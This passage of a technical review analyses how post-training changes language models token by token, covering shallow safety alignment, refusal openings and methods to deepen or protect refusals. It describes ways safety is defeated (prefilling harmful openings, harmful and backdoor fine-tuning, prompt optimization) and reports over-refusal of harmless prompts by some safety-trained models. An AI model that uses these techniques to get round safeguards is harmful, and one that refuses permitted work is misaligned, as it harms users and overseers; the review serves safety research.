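The opposite happens when several tokens are almost tied. Suppose the chat model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, and the base model gives them 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.26. The chat model's first choice is the base model's fourth, so the position counts as shifted, but the divergence is only 0.0016 nats. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, swapping them produces a divergence of only 0.0008 nats. Rounding differences between two programs that run the same weights can be that large.

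A near-tie can also make the class arbitrary. In the Superman example, the chat model gave "artists" a probability three percentage points higher than "writers". With slightly different rounding, it might have produced "writers", the base model's first choice, and the position would have been classed as unshifted instead of marginal. The divergence would have been practically the same, about 0.44 nats.

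Rank doesn't reflect changes in confidence either. If the base model gives its top token a probability of 0.3 and post-training raises that to 0.99, the position counts as unshifted, but the divergence is at least 1.1 nats. Greedy decoding picks the same token in both cases, but with random sampling the base model picks another token 70% of the time and the tuned model only 1% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues found an effect of this kind in Mistral-7B v0.2. With greedy decoding and a repetition penalty, the base model scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench without any examples, not far below the 7.00 it reached with URIAL. Its score depended heavily on the temperature, while the tuned model did about equally well at every temperature they tried. They conclude that fine-tuning reshapes the distribution so that even quite random sampling produces good text. Counting rank shifts in greedy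 answers does not capture this change, which may be one of the more useful effects of post-training.

Base rank also covers only the tokens that the chat model chose, so it misses tokens that training made less likely. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counts these "base-favored" tokens, which have a higher probability in the base model than in the tuned one. It found about 45 in the first three positions after adversarial prompts and 30 after ordinary instructions. The numbers were 35 and 25 from around the fifteenth position on. Most were punctuation, formatting and other structural tokens.

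The number of base-favored tokens doesn't establish that safety training was incomplete, though the paper takes these tokens as a sign that it was. Probabilities add up to 1, so training that raises the probability of some tokens must lower that of others, which makes those others base-favored. The comparison also pairs the base Llama 3.1 8B with the instruct Llama 3 8B, which Meta tuned from a different base model, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with post-training.

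Rank is still useful because it is easy to compute and explain, and it works when a provider reveals only the top few tokens. But a table of rank classes is much more informative if it also gives each class's share of the total KL.

### Position or token?

A list of frequently shifted tokens doesn't separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. "Thank", for example, occurs mostly at the very start of a reply, where the models' predictions differ most anyway, so it might be on the list because of the word, its position, or both.

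Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, separate the two with a simple subtraction. Let $\bar D(t)$ be the average divergence at position $t$ over all responses. If a token $w$ occurs $n$ times, at positions $t_1, \dots, t_n$, with divergences $D_1, \dots, D_n$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar D(t_i)}_{\text{position baseline}} \;+\; \underbrace{r_w}_{\text{token residual}}$$

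If "Sure" always occurs at position 1 with an average divergence of 4 nats, and the average for all responses at that position is 3 nats, then its position baseline is 3 nats and its residual is 1 nat. A token whose divergence is high only because it comes early has a residual near zero.

Fu and colleagues compare the same weights under two prompts, rather than a base model with its post-trained version. The weights are those of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that was already post-trained. The "student" is given only a harmful request, while the "teacher" is also given an instruction to refuse. The divergence therefore measures what the instruction changes, and Fu and colleagues use it to train the student to refuse without the instruction.

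They replayed 500 responses that the student had written to harmful prompts. The divergence was highest in the first 10 tokens and had largely faded after 30. The ten tokens with the highest average divergence included "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", which begin a compliant answer, and formatting marks such as the double asterisk for bold type. For these tokens the residual was larger than the baseline, so an early position does not explain their high divergence.

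In replay, the divergence at a position depends only on the text before it, not on the token the student writes there. If the student answers the same prompt twice, once starting with "Sure" and once with "I", position 1 has the same divergence both times. A large residual for "Sure" therefore means that the instruction changes the predictions most in contexts where the student tends to write "Sure". The ranking also included tokens with as few as 15 occurrences, so some of the top ten residuals will be large partly by luck.

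Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, go further and sort positions by meaning. They too compare a student with a teacher that has the same starting weights and a safety prompt. About 8% of positions held 80% of the KL. Within this high-divergence subset, they looked at the top token of each model and formed six classes:

| Class | Student's and teacher's top tokens | Counted as safety-relevant |
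|---|---|---|
| Pivot | The teacher turns away from the task: "The" becomes "But" | Yes |
| Intent | Doing the task gives way to assessing it: "make" becomes "check" | Yes |
| Risk | A word for harm or refusal, such as "illegal" | Yes |
| Function | Articles, prepositions, punctuation | No |
| Consistent | The same token, with different probabilities | No |
| Other | Mostly words specific to the task | No |

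The three safety-relevant classes made up 29.0% of the tokens in the subset and 48.3% of its KL. Safety-relevant tokens thus had, on average, more than twice the KL of the others, but slightly over half of the subset's KL still fell on tokens that Liu and colleagues consider irrelevant to safety. In the complete responses, the safety-relevant classes accounted for roughly 2% of the tokens and 39% of the KL.

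Liu and colleagues report that safety-relevant tokens account for a much lower share of all KL, averaging 7.3% during training, and take this as confirmation that differences in style dominate. But they were training the student on exactly those tokens. As the student learns to match the teacher there, the tokens' share of the remaining divergence should fall, even if they dominated at the start.

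A further experiment casts doubt on the labels themselves. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on one class at a time and measured how often it then responded safely to harmful prompts. The average before training was 54.4%:

| Class used for training | Safe responses | Tokens per training example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 89.3% | 0.45 |
| Risk | 83.9% | 1.14 |
| Consistent | 79.3% | 115.17 |
| Other | 79.1% | 7.13 |
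| Pivot | 78.0% | 0.33 |
| Function | 75.6% | 1.79 |

The safety-relevant classes gave far more improvement per token, which supports the idea behind the classification. But training on articles and punctuation alone still raised the rate of safe responses by 21 points, apparently because even these tokens can occur where the response could become either safe or unsafe.

### Does a small share of shifted tokens mean that only style changed?

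Lin and colleagues concluded that post-training mainly teaches a base model to write in the style of an AI assistant, and that the knowledge in its answers comes from pre-training. The evidence for the claim about knowledge is fairly good for general questions to the chat models of 2023. The facts mostly appeared at unshifted positions, and URIAL got similar answers from base models without further training. The claim about style relies on the small number of shifted tokens, which can't support it.

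Training that is meant to add knowledge can shift even fewer tokens. In continual pre-training, developers go on training a base model to predict ordinary text, but from one field. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPT*, did this with mathematical and medical text. Their method copies the layers that matter least for general knowledge and trains only the copies. They then applied the rank classes to the models' output on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and did the same for ordinary training of all the weights:

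| Field and method | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, ADEPT | 91.51% | 7.25% | 1.24% |
| Mathematics, all weights | 85.45% | 10.18% | 4.37% |
| Medicine, ADEPT | 88.78% | 9.04% | 2.18% |
| Medicine, all weights | 75.59% | 18.80% | 5.61% |

The tokens that ADEPT shifted most strongly were terms such as "theorem" and "equation" in mathematics and "diagnosis" and "prescription" in medicine. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 7 to 14 points, depending on the base model. Judged only by the number of shifted positions, this training would be more superficial than Llama-2's chat tuning, which left 77.7% of positions unshifted.

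The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since the models and prompts differ and much of MMLU isn't about mathematics. But they show that what a model can do can change even when few positions shift. Results from reasoning models also support this. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks left 95.1% of positions unshifted, and *Sparse but Critical* traces a gain in mathematical accuracy to a small fraction of tokens.

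Replay also tends to undercount changes in content, because the base model's predictions are conditioned on the tuned model's words. Lin and colleagues give an example, though they present it as knowledge lost in fine-tuning and don't draw this conclusion from it. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral's instruct model answered that it had not, while the base model with URIAL answered "Yes" and correctly named Meta.

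In a replay of the wrong answer, position 1 is marginal if the base model ranks "Yes" first and "No" second. After "No, Facebook", almost any language model will continue by denying the change of name, so most of the remaining positions are likely to be unshifted. The count of shifted tokens is therefore zero or close to it, even though the answer has changed from true to false.

The label "style" also fits safety wording poorly. When asked for a good twist in a murder mystery, Llama-2-70b-chat replied that it could not promote harmful activities and suggested a scavenger hunt. The base model with URIAL offered ten plot ideas. Words like "cannot" count as stylistic tokens in the 2023 analysis, but here they distinguish a refusal from a helpful answer.

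*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tests the distinction more directly. It isolates the part of alignment that only restyles the choice of tokens and adds it to the base model. This was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but the fully aligned model still did better on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The KL divergence from the aligned model also stayed above zero. The safety result suggests that refusal, which changes an answer more than almost anything else, needs only a shallow change in how the model picks its words.

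## Safety training and the first tokens of a response

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training changes the base model's predictions mainly in the first few tokens of a response, just enough to produce a basic refusal. They call this shallow safety alignment. A model with deep safety alignment would also return to a refusal after its response had begun harmfully.

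Qi and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 judged whether each response was harmful. The chat models' refusals hardly varied in how they began. Llama's chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

### Replaying harmful answers

The team paired each instruction with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then ran both models on these pairs and computed the KL divergence from the chat model to the base model at each token of the answer. In both model families, the divergence was far higher in the first few tokens than later on.

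Newer models have a similar profile. For Llama 3.1 8B on HEx-PHI prompts, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* reports a divergence that starts at about 1.8 and falls to about 0.5. Fu and colleagues found a related early peak in Qwen3-0.6B, but that peak reflects the effect of a safety prompt rather than of training.

The chat models would rarely write the answers that Qi and colleagues replayed. This doesn't matter at position 1, but from position 2 on, the context includes the beginning of a harmful answer, and such contexts have almost no weight in the divergence between the two models' own responses.

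The later part of the curve therefore covers contexts that safety training hardly reached. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. The curve doesn't show whether the chat model's ordinary refusals differ from what the base model would write, because it includes no refusals. Qi and colleagues also describe the early peak as most of the KL "budget", but this is only a loose description because a third model wrote the text.

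To learn about ordinary refusals, we have to replay them. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) replayed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's safe responses to harmful questions. They ranked tokens by how much more probable the instruct model made them than the base model did, averaged over all positions. The top ten were "I", "'m", the comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Some of these belong to an opening like "I'm sorry, but I cannot", but "or" and "Such" probably come later, so training seems to have changed more of the refusal than its first words.

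### What a refusal phrase does to a base model

Qi and colleagues also tested how much of the chat models' safety a good opening can supply. They started the base models' answers with a refusal phrase and let the models continue. The share of harmful responses fell sharply:

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
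| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the chat versions gave harmful responses in 0% and 2.1% of cases. A base model has evidently learned from ordinary text that the requested content seldom follows "I apologize, but I cannot". Training could therefore make a model look safe just by raising the probability of such phrases, and the early peak in the divergence suggests that it largely does this.

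But all the instructions in this test were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested short openings on both harmful and safe requests. When its response opened with "I'm sorry", the base model refused both kinds, including a harmless question about stopping a Python process. A fixed refusal phrase doesn't help a model decide when to refuse, which is a large part of what safety training is for.

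Other openings can help with that decision. After one form of "Okay", the base model reasoned about the request before answering, planning an explanation for the Python question and recognizing an unsafe request as illegal. With different punctuation and spacing around the same word, it went straight into harmful instructions. The rate of harmful responses to unsafe requests was 0.2% with the first form and 42.4% with the second. The opening seems to work by indicating what kind of text will follow, and the punctuation and spacing contribute to that as well as the word.

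Many base models already refuse some harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested three base models on 200 harmful requests. Qwen refused 97.5% of them, LLaMA 47.5% and Ministral 29.5%, and instruction tuning raised all three rates. In the comments under *Base LLMs refuse too*, its author reports that an older base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13% of harmful requests. With a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused all of them, though often incompetently.

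Developers have also begun to teach refusal during pre-training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset of harmful web pages rewritten as dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added safety reflections to pre-training text and tested the resulting base models before any fine-tuning. Attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model, compared with 2.92% and 1.01% against models trained with two versions of the method.

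If a base model already refuses almost every harmful request, the early peak could shrink or disappear, even though refusals would still depend just as much on their opening words. *Base LLMs refuse too* also reports that in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, a vector taken from the chat model's activations could both induce and suppress refusals in the base model. Chat tuning therefore apparently strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

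### Why the change is concentrated at the start

Qi and colleagues attribute this to training data that rarely include responses that begin harmfully. People writing examples for SFT would not naturally write half a harmful answer followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it is almost never penalized for continuing a harmful opening.

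They illustrate this with an extreme case. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to an instruction $x$, with first token $h_1$. The aligned model's probability of writing it is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can reduce the left side to zero by making only the first factor zero. The second factor can stay at 1, meaning the model would still finish the answer every time if the answer's first token were supplied.

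*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a second explanation, based on the gradient, the signal used to adjust the model's weights during training. In SFT, the gradient on the correct token's logit has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 at the start of a refusal, the gradient has size 0.98. If it gives "request" a probability of 0.99 after "I cannot fulfill your", the gradient has size 0.01. The first few tokens of the refusal therefore produce the largest gradients, and the base model can already predict the rest.

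Their theorem makes this precise. It assumes autoregressive consistency: for any small $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model is nearly certain of every next token in the alignment data,

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

The assumption covers harmful responses as well as refusals. When a distribution is this concentrated, changing the logits barely changes the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a matrix $A_t$, which holds the derivative of each token's probability with respect to each logit, and show that $\|A_t\|_F^2 < 2\epsilon$. If the logits change by no more than a constant $C$ per unit change in the weights, the gradient of the probabilities at late positions is below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. The first training step leaves the late positions nearly as predictable as before,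 so the same argument applies to the next step. The argument holds for both SFT and DPO.

Besides $C$, the theorem needs upper limits on the second derivatives and on the loss gradient. It also caps the learning rate at a value inversely proportional to the number of steps, so the total distance the weights can move stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts. Safety training in practice may exceed that limit.

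The near-certainty assumption also fits real text poorly. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off at around 0.5, which they call evidence for a "soft" version of the assumption. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, however, the bound on $\|A_t\|_F^2$ is 1, and even two tokens tied at 0.5 give only 0.25, so the inequality no longer excludes any possible value. The signal at a typical late token would be about half that at an unlikely first token, and a refusal has many late tokens. The effect is probably real, but the theorem doesn't show that it is large enough to explain the observed profile.

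*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* proposes instead that later tokens get a weaker training signal because of their position. It argues that late tokens depend on longer chains of context, which dilute their gradients, while early tokens also receive gradient from the loss at every later position. The first claim is doubtful for a transformer, because every position passes through the same number of layers and has its own term in the loss. The second is true of the intermediate vectors at early positions, but the extra gradient trains those vectors to support later predictions, which doesn't necessarily make the model better at predicting the early tokens themselves.

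The two gradient accounts differ on late tokens to which the base model assigns low probability. These tokens should be hard to train if position is what matters, but as easy to train as opening tokens if what matters is the base model's confidence. The result of Qi and colleagues' attempt to deepen the alignment of Llama-2-7B-Chat favors the second account.

### Training that reaches further into the response

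They fine-tuned the model on what they call safety recovery examples. Each consists of a harmful instruction, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and then, without any transition, a refusal. In half of the examples $k$ was 0, which makes the response an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. They used 256 of these examples. To preserve the model's other behavior, they also trained it on harmless instructions paired with its original answers.

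After this training, the model diverged much more from the base model at later positions in the harmful answers. When a response already began with 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original chat model continued harmfully in 42% to 57% of cases, and the retrained one in 3% to 5%. In a general comparison against an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell only slightly after retraining, from 51.8% to 49.5%. A few hundred examples were enough to teach the model to refuse as late as 100 tokens into a response. This suggests that the original training left these positions unchanged mainly because it had no examples of refusals there.

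Reasoning models write out their thinking before the answer, so their responses have two beginnings, the start of the thinking and the start of the answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that a model's internal vectors at the start of the thinking strongly indicate whether it will refuse or comply, and that later thinking often has little influence on the outcome. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), by contrast, reports that in poorly aligned reasoning models, a classifier trained on internal vectors detected a strong tendency to refuse through most of the thinking, then a sharp drop in the last tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models such as Phi and Qwen3-thinking had little or no drop. A profile of a reasoning model should therefore mark where the answer begins, since averaging over absolute positions would blur that point.

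*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) trains reasoning models to assess a request's intent in their thinking. Another model scores the thinking and the answer on four criteria, including whether the two agree, and reinforcement learning trains the reasoning model to score higher. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, the average on safety tests rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8.

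The divergence from the model before safety training was high throughout the response on safety data but very low on general data. That earlier model was a reasoning model that had already gone through post-training, so the profile isolates the safety training and isn't comparable in size with Qi and colleagues' profiles. The low divergence on general data makes a broad change of style unlikely. On safety data, though, the model has learned a new form of response, in which it assesses the request, explains the problem, refuses and suggests alternatives. Some of the sustained divergence may come from this form and its wording.

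In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that a short span determines the rest of the response and try to use this to make models safer. A system prompt tells the model to write one line on the user's intent, then a decision such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and only then its reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model if its decision fits whether the conversation is known to be harmful. This version raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of safe responses from 59.9% to 90.4% on five multi-turn tests. The model also refused more harmless prompts, with refusals rising from 10.0% to 20.4% on one test.

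To isolate the effect of training, Ma and colleagues compared the trained and untrained models under the same system prompt. The divergence was spread over the positions before the decision, peaked near it and then faded. They interpret this to mean that training changed how the model assesses a request. But they replayed responses that the original model wrote without the system prompt, which normally contain no line on intent and no decision. They marked the decision on the plot where it falls in the model's own responses, so the peak near that mark could be a coincidence. Replaying the trained model's own responses would be a better test.

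Their interventions are more convincing. On 104 held-out conversations, they replaced the model's decision with REFUSE or COMPLY and let the model write only the reply. After REFUSE, even the untrained models always replied safely. COMPLY made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained ones stayed far safer, so training had changed the reply as well as the decision. But this protection weakened as more of a harmful reply followed a forced REFUSE. The decline was gradual in Llama, while in Qwen3-8B the trained model soon did little better than the untrained one.

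OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes safety training that rewards models for being as helpful as they can within the safety rules, rather than aiming for a refusal. A reply to a borderline request may then answer part of it and leave out the dangerous detail. Such a reply has no standard opening. We expect the divergence to rise where the reply omits something, so measuring only the first ten tokens could miss it.

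### Does a deeper profile make a model safer?

The practical argument for deeper alignment is that a model is easier to manipulate, in several known ways, if it refuses only through its opening words. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples increased the divergence late in the response and made the model more resistant to every attack they tried, though not equally. One attack, which optimizes the wording of the prompt, still succeeded 18.4% of the time on HEx-PHI, down from 36.5%.

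*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* reports an even larger change. During generation, its method lowers the score of every token that the base model favors more than the aligned model does. Divergence from the base model rose to about 10 at the start of the response and 6 later, and the rate of harmful continuations after a four-token harmful beginning fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. But the method is designed to push the output away from the base model, so the higher divergence is not independent evidence of why the model became safer.

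KL divergence also doesn't measure safety, so a sustained divergence on safety data doesn't show whether a model refuses the right requests. A chat model retrained to answer everything in French would diverge from its base model at every position and might be no safer than before. In a less extreme case, Sun and colleagues trained the SAVeR² model without harmless examples, and it refused 47.7% of harmless prompts on average, compared with 4.7% for the original model. With harmless examples, the figure was 22.3%.

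Lyu and colleagues have the most direct evidence that depth is not enough. They gave Llama-2-7b-Chat further safety training of three kinds, then made it continue from a harmful passage of 25 to 100 tokens, either at the start of the response or partway through a refusal. The ranges are the shares of harmful continuations across passage lengths:

| Further training | Passage at the start | Passage within a refusal |
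|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from a harmful passage within a refusal | 7–21% | 3–6% |

Training on harmful starts helps in both situations, but much less in the one it didn't cover. A profile computed on answers that are harmful from the first token would not show this difference, because none of those answers starts as a refusal and then turns harmful.

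A deep profile isn't necessary for safer responses either, if Ma and colleagues' measurements are right. Their trained model was much safer in ordinary use, even though its divergence from the untrained model faded after the decision. So a deeper profile accompanies some kinds of safety but doesn't reliably predict safety. A better predictor would be the probability that the model returns to a refusal after $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, measured for several values of $k$ and for harmful passages in different places. Estimating this probability also requires replaying text the model would rarely write, but unlike KL, it measures the behavior we care about.

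### Later fine-tuning changes the first tokens most

The first tokens of a response are also vulnerable when someone fine-tunes a chat model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six updates. They then measured how far the fine-tuned model diverged from the original at each token of the fine-tuned model's own responses. The divergence was by far the highest in the first tokens.

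This happens so fast because the gradients are large on the first tokens. The chat model gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability, so those tokens have a high loss. Once the opening is in place, later tokens are already fairly probable, so there is little left to learn.

Harmless training data can also weaken refusals. *DataShield* (2026) ranks harmless examples by how much they are likely to degrade safety. Models fine-tuned on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples showed very low token-wise divergence from the original aligned model on HEx-PHI.

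If the first tokens matter most, protecting them should preserve most of the safety. Qi and colleagues tested this with a training objective that multiplies the usual gradient at each position $t$ by a weight

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original chat model and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. At the start the two are identical and the weight is 1. It falls as training makes the token more probable than it was originally, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it fall faster. The team set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 at position 1, to 2 at positions 2 to 5, and to 0.1 after that. By the time a token is 2.7 times as probable as before, its weight is 0.76 at position 1, 0.24 at positions 2 to 5, and 0.95 later. Training can thus still change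 most of the response freely.

For Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose rate of harmful responses was at most 1.7% before fine-tuning, the results were:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful, ordinary training | Harmful, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 10.9% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
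| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint preserved most of the refusals, even when the training data was meant to remove them. It lowered scores only slightly on two of the harmless tasks and by about four points on mathematics. Ordinary training on the same three harmless tasks left the rate of harmful responses from Gemma's chat model below 3%, so the constraint had little room to reduce it.

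Wang and colleagues constrain particular tokens instead of positions. They first tested how much the 50 top-ranked tokens in their comparison of Qwen2.5-7B with its instruct version affect safety. Adding 5 to the logits of these tokens at every step in Qwen2.5-7B cut harmful responses from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. Banning the 50 tokens raised the rate only from 33.5% to 41.5%. The drop to 0.5% probably overstates the tokens' importance, because adding 5 to a logit multiplies a token's odds by about 150, and a model pushed that hard toward "I", "cannot" and commas may be unable to give a useful answer to anything.

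During fine-tuning on mathematics mixed with harmful examples, the instruct model's confidence in these tokens and its rate of safe responses both fell. Wang and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the relative probabilities of the top-ranked tokens close to their original values at every position and leaves other tokens largely unconstrained. Four models trained with this penalty on data containing up to 10% harmful examples gave harmful responses 6% to 9% of the time on one test and 14% to 30% on another. Their task accuracy was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

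Wang and colleagues' method also has to work around shallow alignment in its reference model, the original chat model. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the beginning of that answer can lower the probability the reference model assigns to refusal words. Wang and colleagues therefore compute its predictions both with and without the user's prompt and mix the two, with a weight that depends on how widely the probability is spread over the safety tokens.

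## Reinforcement learning and the decision points in reasoning

Whether a chat model refuses is usually decided within the first few tokens of its response, but a solution to a hard mathematics problem can go wrong at any point. RLVR gives each answer a single score, which doesn't show where the error occurred. *Sparse but Critical* has the most detailed measurements of where in a response RLVR changes the model's behavior.

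The Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by RLVR, one using the SimpleRL recipe and the other using DAPO. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The team sampled 32 responses per problem from each RLVR model and replayed them through the base model.

### Two recipes and their limits

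Both recipes build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to each problem, and a checker gives response $i$ a reward $R_i$ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every token in the response then gets the same score, the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight responses are right, each token in those two gets an advantage of 1.73, and each token in the other six gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

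Two limits keep the model from changing too fast. The clip stops a token in a correct response from contributing to the update once the token has become more than 1.2 times as probable as it was when the model wrote the response. A KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference model. SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe, keeps both limits. DAPO drops the KL penalty and raises the upper clip from 1.2 to 1.28, a change known as clip-higher. It also skips problems on which the responses in the group are all correct or all wrong.

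The upper clip matters mainly for improbable tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 20%, but one at 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. If its probability rose exactly to the limit after each round of sampling, it would need 22 rounds to reach 0.5 with a clip of 1.2, and 16 with DAPO's clip of 1.28. DAPO therefore makes it easier for a token that was unlikely under the base model to become the most likely one.

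### How many positions change

The team measured JS divergence at every position and looked more closely at those above 0.1, which we can call divergent. The main results on AIME 2024 were:

| | SimpleRL | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (base model: 8.2%) | 25.5% | 44.8% |
| Positions with near-zero divergence | over 98% | over 83% |
| At divergent positions: new top token was in the base model's top three | over 90% | over 80% |
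| At divergent positions: new top token had a base probability below 1% | almost none | about 5% |

DAPO multiplied the base model's accuracy by more than five but left its predictions nearly unchanged at five out of six positions. Since DAPO has no KL penalty, the penalty can't be the main reason the changes are so sparse.

The two 32B models differ in more than their clipping limits, so the team also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO on the same data, changing only the upper limit. With the tighter limit, fewer positions diverged noticeably, but the largest divergences were larger.

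The team found similarly sparse changes in Mistral-Small-24B after SimpleRL training, and in Qwen3-8B after nearly twice as many training steps as the 7B models received. This suggests that the sparsity isn't specific to Qwen2.5 base models, which already answer questions much as chat models do, so RLVR may have had less to change in them.

The sampling cut-off doesn't explain the sparsity either. The team normally sampled responses with top-p truncation at 0.7, and it found the same pattern at 0.8 and 0.9.

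The team also tracked the change during training by running the final 7B model's responses through earlier checkpoints. Divergence from the base model rose steadily, and fastest at the positions where it was already highest. The set of divergent positions grew more similar to the final set, slowly at first and then quickly near the end. Some of that late increase in similarity is unavoidable because the late checkpoints are nearly identical to the final model.

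### Early, late and scattered changes

For both 32B models, the average divergence peaks at the start of a response, falls through the middle and rises slightly at the end. The team attributes the early peak to decisions about the overall approach, and the late rise to how the model formats its answer and when it stops. Both explanations are plausible, but the averages aren't enough to confirm them. An unfamiliar prompt format could also raise the first few values.

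Single responses also have peaks scattered between the opening and the final answer, so someone who read only those two parts would miss many of the places where RLVR changed the direction of the model's reasoning.

Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the share of shifted tokens fell steeply late in the solution, after staying fairly stable over the first 60%. They measured this in a GRPO-trained model's solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They interpret the drop as the model returning to its old high-probability choices and no longer exploring.

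The two results may be compatible. If the model's new choice was second or third in the old ranking, the token doesn't count as shifted, even though the divergence can be large. Huang and colleagues' main models had also already gone through post-training, so they had presumably learned how to present an answer and stop, whereas Qwen2.5-32B had more of this to learn from RLVR. The steep fall needn't mean that exploration has collapsed, because the end of a solution often only restates a result already reached.

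### Does RLVR act mainly where the model is uncertain?

The entropy of a next-token distribution measures how undecided the model is:

$$H_t = -\sum_v P_t(v)\,\log P_t(v)$$

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero if one token has all the probability and about 0.69 nats if two tokens each have half. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works mainly through the minority of positions where entropy is high.

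Wang and colleagues first computed the entropy at more than a million positions in Qwen3-8B's solutions to AIME problems. It was below 0.01 at about half of them and above 0.672 at a fifth. The tokens with the highest average entropy were often connectives, such as "however", "because" and "wait", or words like "suppose" that introduce an assumption. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. They call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", because the solution can branch there.

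To test whether the forks matter, they changed the sampling temperature separately for positions with entropy above 0.672 (the forks) and below it. Lowering the temperature hurt accuracy far more at the forks than elsewhere. Part of this difference is expected, because lowering the temperature hardly changes a distribution that is already close to certain. Raising the temperature worked much better at the forks than elsewhere, where it could turn the text into nonsense.

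Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained models with DAPO but updated them only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised the AIME 2024 score by 7.7 points for Qwen3-32B and 5.2 for Qwen3-14B, and made little difference for Qwen3-8B. Training on the other 80% gave much worse results.

Wang and colleagues also found that RLVR mostly preserves the pattern of uncertainty. After 1,360 steps of ordinary DAPO training, 86.67% of the positions in Qwen3-14B's top fifth by entropy were also in the base model's top fifth, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The entropy of the remaining positions changed little.

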